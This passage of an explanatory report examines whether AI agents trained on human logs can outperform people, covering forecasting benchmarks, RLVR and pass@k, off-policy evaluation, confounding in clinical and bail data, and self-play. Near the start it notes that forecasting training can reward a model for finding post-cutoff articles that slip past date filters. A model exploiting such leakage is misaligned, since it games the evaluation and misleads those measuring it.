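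In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues let the model search the web while training on about 2,100 resolved market questions. It learned to search less, making 2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8, and its probabilities became more reliable. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score (lower is better), against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. A lead of 0.002 on so few questions is close to a tie. All the models searched through the same layers of filters, which blocked pages published after each question's cut-off date. But training rewards anything that improves a forecast, including finding later articles that the filters missed.

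All these comparisons are with other AI models. The market price is a harder standard, since it pools the judgement of everyone who bets. *ForecastGym* (2026) gave several recent models the same dated evidence and compared their forecasts with the price as each question developed. None of them beat the price, and averaging their forecasts didn't help. In a simulation that bet on each model's disagreements with the market and sold at the next step, every model lost money, which makes the 10% return in the earlier simulation look less dependable. Without the evidence, no model beat a constant forecast of 50%. This is a severe test of pretrained knowledge because people rarely bet on questions with obvious answers. A model could fail it and still know, for example, what a controller reset does.

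Training on prices has a drawback too, because the model learns to agree with the crowd. That brings back the human standard that training on outcomes could have avoided. But a single outcome is noisy, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) argues that prices are a better training target for this reason. An event with a true probability of 70% fails to happen 30% of the time, and a good forecast then gets a bad score.

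### The Metaculus Cup

Live tournaments avoid the leakage problem because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts come in. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, said in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, while humans came third and fourth.

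The win is good evidence that AI systems now forecast about as well as very good humans, but it doesn't show that they are clearly better, because luck influences who finishes first in a field that large. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. It also cites a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute that found no statistically significant difference between AI systems and skilled human forecasters.

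The cup also doesn't show what a model can do with a fixed log, because the leading systems read current news. Some also combine several companies' language models or use data from behind paywalls. *Tetlock Among the Machines* attributes much of their strength to how much research they can do. One system read Amharic election results for a question about Ethiopia and, for another question, monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The author still thinks AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, but now considers judgement a smaller part of forecasting. A repair agent with only its pretraining and the shop's log can't gather new facts this way.

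### From forecasts to decisions

Decisions need forecasts of what would happen if someone acted. A shop wants to know whether a machine would work if someone reset the controller, as well as whether it will work next week. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls questions with an "if" conditional, and reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and believe AI still trails the best human forecasters on such questions. A new test is under way.

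A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a decision-maker. Suppose technicians reset controllers only on machines that are nearly beyond repair. The accurate answer to "if someone resets this machine, will it work?" might then be "probably not", because a reset is a sign of a bad machine. But the decision-maker needs to know what effect the reset itself has. The answer to that question may be quite different, and nobody can check it just by waiting for the outcome, because each machine is observed either with the reset or without it.

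### Sampling a good action and recognising it

An agent also has to come up with the action in the first place. For a pretrained model, coverage then means the probability that it gives to a good solution. If each attempt has a probability p of being good, the chance that N independent attempts include at least one good solution is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
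|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

A model that suggests the right repair only once in 1,000 attempts may look useless if you see only one answer, but a batch of 1,000 suggestions has a 63% chance of containing the right one.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this into a general measure. Let π(y|x) be the probability that a good policy gives response y to problem x, and π̂(y|x) the probability that the pretrained model does. Then

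Cov_N = the probability, over the good policy's responses, that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

This ratio is like C but uses the model's probabilities instead of the log's. If a good technician would always reset the controller and the model suggests it once in 1,000 attempts, the ratio is 1,000. The case counts as uncovered with a budget of 500 attempts and as covered with 2,000. A small Cov_N means that few good responses are uncovered. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a small Cov_N is necessary and sufficient for success when someone draws about N samples and keeps the best.

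They also prove that learning to predict text tends to give a model good coverage of what the text contains, which helps explain why further training on a task often works so well after broad pretraining. But they assume that the pretraining data include good responses to the task, and consider good coverage unlikely otherwise. In most cases, nobody can calculate coverage exactly, because it depends on the unknown process that produced the text.

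Keeping the best sample also requires recognising it. Suppose one suggestion in 1,000 is good, and a checker accepts every good one but also 1% of the bad ones. From 1,000 suggestions it will accept about 11, only one of them good. For at least half of the accepted suggestions to be good, the checker can wrongly accept only about one bad suggestion in 1,000. A program that verifies mathematical proofs can be that strict, and good software tests sometimes are. The repair shop's only comparable check is to try the repair, and each trial on a machine already counts as the agent's own experience.

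The shop might instead train a scorer on its log and use it to pick from the model's suggestions. Suppose all 1,000 suggestions are really worth 60 points out of 100. Of these, 950 resemble repairs in the log, and the scorer's errors on them have a standard deviation of 3 points. The other 50 are unusual, and its errors on them have a standard deviation of 15. If the errors follow a bell curve, the top-scoring suggestion will almost certainly be an unusual one, with a score of about 94. Sampling more suggestions makes the overestimate larger. A pessimistic penalty on suggestions with little evidence in the log would prevent this mistake, but it would also reject most of the unusual suggestions, which were the reason for using a pretrained model.

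Wen and colleagues propose using their predictor as such a scorer, to reward a program for generating promising research ideas. Its 77% accuracy was measured on ideas that nobody had selected for scoring well with the predictor, so accuracy could be lower once a program searches for high-scoring ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar proposal, and acknowledges that it has too few experiments to show how well its predictor would choose ideas in practice.

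Some evidence suggests that this kind of selection can help when it draws on real results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of AI experiments to test whether language models could rank untried changes. Knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting improved the rankings considerably. When models used this knowledge to choose which experiments to pursue over several rounds, the best improvement they found was 15.8% larger, while knowledge from other settings made it 11.6% larger. Adding such knowledge could improve the rankings more than switching to a different model.

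### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Developers can also train a model on its own successes if they have a reliable checker. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model learns from its own attempts rather than from a fixed log, but RLVR shows whether pretrained coverage still limits a model that can try things and see what works.

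*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The comparison used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original "base" models caught up and solved more problems. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

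Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find its good solutions more often but gives it no fundamentally new ones. They inspected a sample of the hardest solved problems to check whether the base models were just guessing, and found valid reasoning for most of them. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model increased the number of problems a model could solve. The researchers left open whether much longer training, better exploration or interaction with an environment would change the result.

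Pass@k can make useful learning hard to see. A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the success rate to 60% makes the model far more useful, but pass@256 hardly changes. If training also lowers the success rate on another problem from 2% to 0.05%, pass@256 on that problem falls to 12%, and the average pass@256 across the two problems drops.

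Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, base their reply on this arithmetic. Standard training keeps giving the model problems it can already solve, which narrows its range of solutions without increasing the range of problems it can solve. In their experiments, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had never solved in 256 attempts, but it no longer solved a larger number that the base model had. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests.

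This is evidence that pass@k can fall even when a model has learned something new. It doesn't prove that the model couldn't have solved the newly solved problems before. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256, so a score of zero doesn't rule out a rare success. The experiments also used only models with about 7 billion parameters, trained on one set of mathematics problems.

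Smaller studies disagree even about the direction of the change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3% in a 14-billion-parameter model, while first-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% in a much smaller model. They still concluded that the model had learned no new way of reasoning, because its internal signals distinguished planted mistakes no better than before. Chen, Zheng and colleagues would count a newly solvable problem as a new ability, so part of the dispute is about what "new ability" means.

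The model's earlier training may explain some of the conflict. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32. The narrowing appeared when the model had first been trained on correct solutions to the same questions. But pass@32 allows only 32 attempts, and the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests sometimes needed hundreds to outperform the models trained with reinforcement learning.

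Many versions of RLVR compare each attempt with the average for the same problem, so if every attempt fails, they all equal the average and the reward gives the model nothing to learn. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by adding a few worked solutions from a teacher before the reinforcement learning, for problems near or just beyond the model's limit. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The models went beyond their original coverage, but the teacher supplied information they didn't have.

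Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) give the clearest account of where the limit lies. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, they trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, did improve pass@128 there, and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the original model almost always failed. The model had learned to combine familiar steps into longer solutions than any in its pretraining.

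The models still had to be familiar with the steps themselves. In a second test, the researchers varied how often pretraining included simple problems set in a particular context, then used reinforcement learning to train the models on harder problems in that context. The skill didn't transfer when pretraining included no such examples or only 0.1%, but with 1% it transferred even to the hardest problems. The models had only 100 million parameters and the problems were artificial, so we can't infer from the 1% how much a large model needs. But the result suggests that a few examples of a task in pretraining can be enough, provided the model can then practise and check its answers.

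An organisation can roughly estimate its model's coverage by withholding some old cases with well-established solutions and asking the model for 100 suggestions on each. A solution with a 3% chance of appearing in each suggestion has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If the right solution appears but the model rarely ranks it first, the logged outcomes may help the agent choose it. The agent probably needs new demonstrations or a different model if the solution never appears. The test uses only problems that somebody has already solved, so it can overstate coverage of actions nobody has tried.

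## Test a claim that an agent beats the people it learned from

The surest way to find out whether an agent does better than the people it learned from is to let it make decisions, but a hospital won't do that without some evidence that patients will be safe. Developers usually get their first evidence by using old records to estimate how well the agent's policy would have done on cases that people handled. This is called off-policy evaluation, and many published claims that an agent beats people depend on it.

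### Reweight the logged episodes

One method looks for logged episodes that happen to follow the new policy and checks how they turned out. Loggers followed some courses of action less often than the new policy would, so each episode gets a weight to correct for this:

w = the product, over all steps, of π(a|h) / μ(a|h)

Here h is everything that has happened in the episode so far, π(a|h) is the new policy's probability of taking the logged action a at that point, and μ(a|h) is the loggers' probability. An episode has a weight of zero if it contains an action the new policy would never take. The estimate is the sum of w × G over all n episodes, divided by n, where G is an episode's result. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

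It fails on the original repair log because no job combines a full test with a replacement. But suppose Ben had run the full test in a tenth of his jobs and then replaced the unit as usual. Then 1,000 jobs would include 550 full tests, 50 of them followed by a replacement. The probability of this routine in the log would be 0.55 × 50/550, or 5%, so each of the 50 jobs would get a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. On average, 42.5 of them would succeed, and 20 × 42.5 / 1,000 gives the correct answer of 85%.

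Chance can distort this estimate badly. If there were 60 such jobs instead of 50, and 51 of them succeeded, the same weight would give a success rate of 102%. Weighted importance sampling avoids impossible results like this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n. The estimate is then 51/60, or 85%.

### How one patient can decide the answer

Dividing by the total weight doesn't help if a few episodes account for most of it. Suppose only ten patients in a log of 1,000 received the treatment an agent recommends. Nine have a weight of 20 each, and six of those nine survived. The tenth received a treatment that doctors chose once in 500 such cases, so that patient has a weight of 500. The agent's estimated survival rate is (120 + 500) / 680, or 91%, if the tenth patient survived, but 120 / 680, or 18%, if that patient died.

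Long tasks make such weights common because the ratios multiply at every step. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate less variable but biases it. A published claim should therefore include the share of total weight that comes from the few most heavily weighted episodes, or the effective sample size described earlier, which is below two for these ten patients.

### Model the values, or combine both methods

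Another method estimates the value of each action with a model. It uses the Bellman update, but replaces the value of the best next action with the average value of the actions the new policy would take next, Σ π(a′|s′) × Q(s′, a′).

This gives 85% for the full test followed by a replacement even on the original repair log, where reweighting failed. However, any error in the model or in the log's description of situations carries over into the estimate. In the earlier example of easy and hard faults, this method would still give 85% for a routine that really fixed 65% of machines. Reweighting would have given the true figure if Ben had run those 50 full tests, because it would have used their actual outcomes.

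The evaluation also needs cases not used in training. Otherwise, an agent that chose an action because of lucky results in the training cases would get credit for the same luck again.

A doubly robust estimate combines the two methods by using the weighted cases to correct the model. For a single decision, with Q̂ as the model's estimate, it is the average over all logged cases of

Q̂(s, π(s)) + w × (G − Q̂(s, a))

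where π(s) is the action the new policy would take. Suppose the model predicts that replacement fixes 80% of machines once the technician has found the fault, when the true figure is 90%. In 700 such cases, technicians replaced 250 units, so each of those has a weight of 2.8 and does 10 points better than predicted on average. The correction is 250 × 2.8 × 10 / 700, or 10 points, which brings the estimate to 90%.

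Suppose the analyst wrongly thinks the technicians replaced half the units and uses a weight of 2. If the model's prediction is right, its errors average zero, so the wrong weight doesn't bias the estimate. If the prediction and the weight are both wrong, the estimate is 87%. Combining the methods protects against an error in either one, but not in both, and a few large weights can still dominate the correction in a long task.

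### When the log leaves out the reason for a decision

All these methods assume that the log records everything that influenced both the decision and the result. Suppose doctors treat 200 patients as follows:

| | Patients | Treated | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 80 | 50% | 40% |
| Mild | 100 | 20 | 90% | 80% |

The treatment raises everyone's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. But a log that omits severity shows only that 58 of the 100 treated patients survived (40 severe and 18 mild), compared with 72 of the 100 untreated patients (8 severe and 64 mild). The treatment looks harmful because the doctors gave it mostly to people who were already more likely to die.

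An agent that learns from this log will never treat anyone. Its predicted survival rate is 72%, compared with the doctors' 65%, but its actual rate would be only 60%, because half its patients would be severe cases with a 40% chance of survival. Treating everyone would result in 70% survival. The log therefore contains enough variety for an agent to beat the doctors, but the missing column causes this agent to do worse than they do.

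Reweighting, modelling and the doubly robust estimate all give 72% here. A larger log would give the same wrong answer with a narrower margin of error. If the log recorded severity, an untreated severe patient would have a weight of 5 and an untreated mild patient a weight of 1.25. The estimate would then be (5 × 8 + 1.25 × 64) / 200 = 60%, which is correct.

Some studies instead compare patients whose doctors happened to follow the agent's advice with those whose doctors didn't. In this example, the odds of death are 46% lower among patients who received what the agent recommended, even though following its advice would cause more deaths. Researchers can adjust the comparison only for factors the log records.

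### Bail decisions and missing results

Court records have another gap. After an arrest in the United States, a judge may release the defendant until trial or keep them in jail. The records show whether released defendants failed to return to court or were arrested again, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. The records alone therefore aren't enough to score a program that would have released those jailed defendants.

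*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) got around part of this problem with data from New York City, where cases went to judges more or less at random and some judges were stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. A program can rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk and jail the riskiest ten. The log shows how the remaining 80 behaved, so a researcher can compare them with the 80 whom the strict judge released. Random assignment makes the two groups of 100 defendants comparable, and the researcher doesn't have to guess how anyone in jail would have behaved.

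By this test, if the stricter judges had chosen the additional people to jail by predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime by jailing 48.2% as many people, or a 75.8% larger reduction at their existing detention rate. This is good evidence that the program ranked risk better than the judges did when deciding whom else to jail.

Reranking all defendants is harder to test because the program would release some people whom the judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that, at the judges' overall jailing rate, the program would cut crime by between 14.4% and 24.7%. The lower figure rests on a worst-case assumption, equivalent to every jailed defendant being certain to commit a crime if released. If crime stayed the same, the program could jail between 18.5% and 41.9% fewer people. The lower figures matter most for a claim that the program beats the judges,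 because they hold even if the judges saw warning signs in the jailed defendants that the records don't contain.

A judge may also be pursuing different goals. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) re-examined the New York data because release decisions that look like mistakes may reflect a judge's preferences or information missing from the record. Its analysis considers a hypothetical judge who predicts risk accurately from the recorded facts and some private ones, then acts on personal priorities. Researchers can call a real judge's predictions mistaken only if no such hypothetical judge could have made the same decisions. Even then, the program has beaten the judges only on the outcome it was built to predict, and the court may care about other outcomes too.

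### Sepsis and the timing of vasopressin

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has been a test case for offline reinforcement learning for years. In 2018, researchers introduced the AI Clinician, which learned from intensive-care records how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give. They reported that death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to the program's recommendations. Critics objected that these patients might have differed in ways the records didn't capture, and that too few patients had received the recommended treatment throughout.

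*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examined a narrower decision. Patients whose blood pressure falls dangerously during sepsis usually receive norepinephrine, and doctors can add a second drug, vasopressin. The agent had to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. It learned from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, with rewards for survival and for improvements such as better blood pressure. The researchers then evaluated its rule on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

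In the outside hospitals, the agent would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started the drug earlier, when the norepinephrine dose was typically 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. The agent's estimated reward, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19% lower (95% interval 9% to 27%) when doctors acted as the agent recommended.

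These results come from several hospital systems, but they provide less evidence about the agent's own choices than the number of patients suggests. At least 56% of the patients from outside hospitals never received vasopressin, although the agent would have given it. Among 2,362 patients for whom the agent and the doctors both chose the drug, only 338 (14%) received it in the hour the agent recommended. In the smaller test on patients from the original hospitals, the interval for the reward difference ran from −48 to 129.

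Confounding could also explain the result. Kalimouttou and colleagues measured how strong it would have to be with an E-value, which for a risk ratio RR above 1 is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Death in septic shock is common, so an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted, which gives the reported E-value of 1.46. An unrecorded factor could account for the whole benefit if it were linked to both the treatment decision and death by risk ratios of about 1.46 each. A missing factor can easily be this strong. In the earlier example, treated patients are four times as likely to be severe cases, and severe patients are at least three times as likely to die.

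Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, name several candidates that were missing from the data, including which antibiotics patients received and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. They also question the rewards. The agent lost 20 points when a patient died and gained one for each reduction in norepinephrine, so a patient whose dose fell in more than 20 separate hours could die and still have a positive total from these two items. The simple rules that the agent beat were weak competitors because they all started vasopressin later than current guidelines and evidence support.

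The result also depended on choices in the analysis, and was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues grouped the data into two-hour periods or gave every part of the reward equal weight. Their tests for false associations found no significant effect where none was possible, as they should. But the odds ratio in one of those tests had an interval of 0.94 to 1.44, wide enough to include an error as large as the claimed benefit. They call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, also said the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

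Earlier randomised evidence gives only partial support for starting vasopressin sooner. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that a trial of 778 patients found no overall survival benefit from adding vasopressin to norepinephrine. Among less severe cases, 26.5% of patients who received vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of those who did not. This fits the agent's preference for starting vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses, but a difference in one subgroup is weak evidence when the trial as a whole found no survival benefit.

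A larger trial is directly testing when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch each month between two policies. One recommends vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the other waits until 0.4. The planned 2,050 patients should be enough to detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points in deaths within 28 days. BiotechHunter's copy of the registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting and gives July 2026 as the completion date for the main data collection.

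If the lower threshold saves more lives, the agent was probably right to recommend earlier treatment. But the trial compares two fixed thresholds, and neither is the agent's rule. Clinicians might get the whole benefit by following the lower threshold, without an agent that reassesses each patient every hour. Testing the claim that the agent beats clinicians would require randomly assigning some patients or hospitals to its advice.

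### A warehouse simulator

A simulator that accurately reproduces the real system can show what would happen after actions that nobody took. In *Learning to Staff*, Kujanpää, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this approach for a warehouse where managers move workers between sorting lines. Their log contained 31,366 work shifts for training and 8,228 for testing, with a record every five minutes. They trained agents on the log, then ran them in two simulators also trained on warehouse data.

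| Method | Throughput compared with replayed human decisions |
|---|---|
| Offline reinforcement learning | +2.4% |
| Cloning, then further training on the best shifts | +2.1% |
| Plain cloning | +1.6% |

Kujanpää and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the agents would outperform managers in a real warehouse. The agents could respond to whatever happened in the simulator, but the managers' decisions came from a recording. Suppose a manager once moved three workers to clear a queue on line 4. If the simulator produces the queue on line 2 instead, the replay still sends the workers to line 4, although the real manager would have changed the plan.

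The clone's result suggests that this problem is large. An exact clone should do about as well as the average of the decisions it copied, but this one gained 1.6%, two thirds of the best agent's lead. Some of the gain may be real, because the program moved a worker only if the model's probability of staying put was below 10%, which would remove some needless moves. But much of it could come from comparing a live policy with a recording.

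The difference between the best agent and the clone is more informative, because both could respond to the simulator, but it is only 0.8 percentage points. The simulator whose errors Kujanpää and colleagues report was off by an average of 15.8% on total throughput. Errors in different directions partly cancel over thousands of shifts, but a consistent 1% error that favoured one style of staffing could produce the whole difference. The researchers also trained each model only once, so their margins of error leave out differences between training runs. A fairer comparison with humans would have managers make the staffing decisions in the simulator.

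### Use what people know but didn't record

Unrecorded knowledge hurts an agent that learns from a log, but the agent may still be able to use it. A doctor may never write down that a patient looks ill, but the decision to treat reveals some of what the doctor saw. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, propose asking doctors what they intend to do and giving the algorithm the answer as another fact about the patient.

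Suppose the hospital also treats a second disease, for which the treatment raises survival from 40% to 60% in severe cases but lowers it from 90% to 80% in mild ones. Doctors again treat 80 of 100 severe patients and 20 of 100 mild ones, and 72% survive. A perfect randomised trial would show 70% survival if everyone received the treatment and 65% if nobody did. If the hospital records the disease but not the severity, an algorithm working alone can do no better than treat everyone, and its 70% survival is below the doctors' 72%. Even an algorithm trained on perfect trial data can therefore do worse than people who see information the trial didn't record.

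An algorithm that knows the doctor's intention can do better. To see why, consider the half of patients whom the doctors would leave untreated. Their survival without treatment is 80%, which the log shows directly. The log doesn't show how they would have done with treatment, but the trial and the log together do:

(survival if everyone is treated − survival of the treated × share treated) / share untreated

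For the second disease this is (70% − 64% × 0.5) / 0.5, or 76%. These patients do better without treatment, so the algorithm should follow the doctors. For the first disease, the same calculation gives (70% − 58% × 0.5) / 0.5, or 82%, against 72% without treatment. The algorithm should therefore overrule the doctors and treat these patients. If the two diseases are equally common, the doctors alone achieve 68.5%, the algorithm alone 70%, and the combination 71%.

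Stensrud and colleagues prove that the best rule of this kind always does at least as well as both the doctors and the best rule that ignores their intentions. This is because a rule that uses the doctor's intention can always copy the doctor or disregard the intention. When the log records everything relevant, the intention adds nothing. The guarantee applies only to the best rule, so one estimated from too little data can still do worse.

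The method needs a reliable estimate of what would happen if everyone received each treatment. This can come from a randomised trial or from some natural experiments, in which something close to chance influences who gets treated, but not from a confounded log. The method also needs doctors to report their intentions honestly. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, point out that doctors have little reason to think hard about a choice the algorithm will ignore, especially after it has overruled them several times.

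For long treatments, Laurendeau and colleagues let the doctor decide until the algorithm predicts that it would do better, then switch to the algorithm. The algorithm learns from the doctor's real decisions up to that point, so it doesn't need data on what an overruled doctor would have done. The best rule of this kind is again at least as good as using either one alone. They illustrate it with a back-pain trial of 630 patients. The trial didn't record what the physicians would have recommended, so they added a hypothetical set of 1,000 ordinary patient records. The example shows how to do the calculation, but not that real patients benefit.

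This approach weakens the objection that unrecorded human knowledge always puts an algorithm at a disadvantage. But the combined system needs a person to examine each patient and form a judgement, so its success wouldn't show that an agent trained on the log could beat that person on its own.

### Which evidence deserves more trust

The table lists common kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. The order assumes that each study is well run, since a careful natural experiment is worth more than a small, badly run trial.

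| Evidence that the agent beats people | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|
| The agent's own estimate of its value | It counts lucky results and repeats every error made in training |
| A score in a simulator built from the log | The simulator may be wrong, or the humans may be unable to respond to it |
| Off-policy evaluation on separate cases | A few cases may dominate, and the log may omit reasons for decisions |
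| Real use without random assignment | The agent may get easier cases, or conditions may change |
| Off-policy evaluation where chance determined the decisions or who made them | It covers only decisions that somebody made |
| Random assignment of cases to the agent or to people | It applies to the people, cases and outcomes in the trial |

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a dissertation by Islam (2026), shows why real use alone isn't enough to test such a claim. Islam trained a tutoring program on students' recorded choices about how to work through problems, then used it in a real class. The program let students choose for themselves and stepped in only when their choice differed from its own. These students scored higher on the final test than students whose exercises followed an expert-designed scheme with no individual guidance. This is stronger evidence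 than a result from old records, but Islam had augmented the expert comparison group, so the study wasn't a clean randomised trial. The comparison also doesn't show whether the program chose better than the students it had learned from.

The groups in a randomised comparison should match the claim. A trial that randomises patients between drugs can show which drug works better, but testing whether the agent beats doctors also requires a group in which doctors decide as they normally would. If doctors will receive the agent's advice and make the final decision, the trial needs a group in which they do that too. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) cites a review of 53 articles that measured people alone, algorithms alone and people with algorithmic help. The people with help did best in only 16. An agent that beats doctors on its own may therefore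 bring little benefit as an adviser.

Such trials can be expensive. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of cases needed in each group is about

7.84 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. In the first example, comparing the doctors' 65% survival with the 70% from treating everyone would take about 1,370 patients per group, or 2,740 in all.

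For one-off decisions, a trial can need fewer patients if it asks the doctor for a choice first and randomises only when the agent disagrees. In this example, the doctors and the agent disagree about the half of patients whom the doctors wouldn't treat. Survival in that half is 72% under the doctors and 82% under the agent, so about 275 patients per group would be enough. The hospital would need to see about 1,100 patients to find them, 60% fewer than in the ordinary trial. The doctors would have to commit to their choices before learning who will decide. Those recorded choices would also provide the data needed to test a combined rule.

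## Compare agents trained on logs with agents that gather their own experience

Losing a game harms nobody, so game researchers can measure how well their agents play by letting them play, instead of estimating it. They can train one agent on records of human games and another on games it plays against itself, then count each agent's wins. Silver and Sutton rely partly on such results when they argue that agents must learn mostly from their own experience. Their argument has three premises, and coverage supports some of them better than others.

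### The argument for experience

Silver and Sutton start with the supply of data. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge extracted from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit", because developers have used up most of the sources that could improve a strong agent, or soon will. This is a forecast about how much useful material is left and how much training methods can get out of it, and it doesn't follow from anything about coverage. An agent that cloned the repair log reached 60.5%, while one that backed up values from the same log reached 85%, so a better method can sometimes substitute for more data.

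They also argue that new data must come from a process that improves with the agent, because "any static procedure for synthetically generating data will quickly become outstripped". Coverage supports part of this argument. As a policy moves away from the logged behavior, it reaches situations that are rare in the log, so the log has less evidence about how to improve it further. But coverage doesn't determine how soon an agent outstrips its data. The log of random button presses described earlier was enough for an agent to solve 95% of nine-button puzzles, although nobody in it was trying to solve them. The claim that this happens "quickly" is therefore a prediction that will be right for some tasks and wrong for others. It fits games with an opponent well, because a log of weak players contains few replies from strong ones, while an agent that plays itself always has an opponent of its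 own strength.

The remaining premise is that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside what people have recorded. For technologies, this follows from the two-worlds argument. If nobody has ever made a certain alloy, the records may be identical whether it turns out strong or brittle. Theorems, however, follow from axioms that people have already written down. Finding a proof can take millions of attempts and a reliable way to check them, but no new facts about the world. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with a log of about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by practicing with a program that checks proofs exactly.

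The argument for a human-level cap applies most strongly to imitation and training on human ratings. Silver and Sutton write that when training is centred on people, "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". They propose "grounded" rewards, which come from the results of an action. The repair log already contains such rewards and lacks only the agent's own choice of what to try.

The lack of that choice matters more in some fields than in others. Johannes Kepler discovered the shape of planetary orbits largely from observations that Tycho Brahe had left behind. A log of decisions usually lacks the results of many actions that nobody tried, but Brahe's record had no such gaps because planets move the same way whatever astronomers do.

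### Backgammon, Go and StarCraft

The oldest comparison is between two backgammon programs that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM. Neurogammon, from the late 1980s, learned to copy an expert's choice of moves. A few years later, TD-Gammon learned from the results of games against itself and became a much stronger player. Its best versions still relied on some human knowledge, because they also used descriptions of the board that Tesauro had designed for Neurogammon.

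DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero project made a closer comparison in 2017. The researchers trained the same network design on human Go games and, separately, through self-play. The network trained on human games remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play version was the stronger player after about a day. This is good evidence that self-play can beat cloning, but the project didn't test offline reinforcement learning on the human games, so it doesn't show how self-play compares with that method. A later DeepMind project, AlphaStar Unplugged, applied offline reinforcement learning to human replays of the strategy game StarCraft II and found that it beat cloning. The original AlphaStar first cloned human games and then practised against a league of versions of itself.

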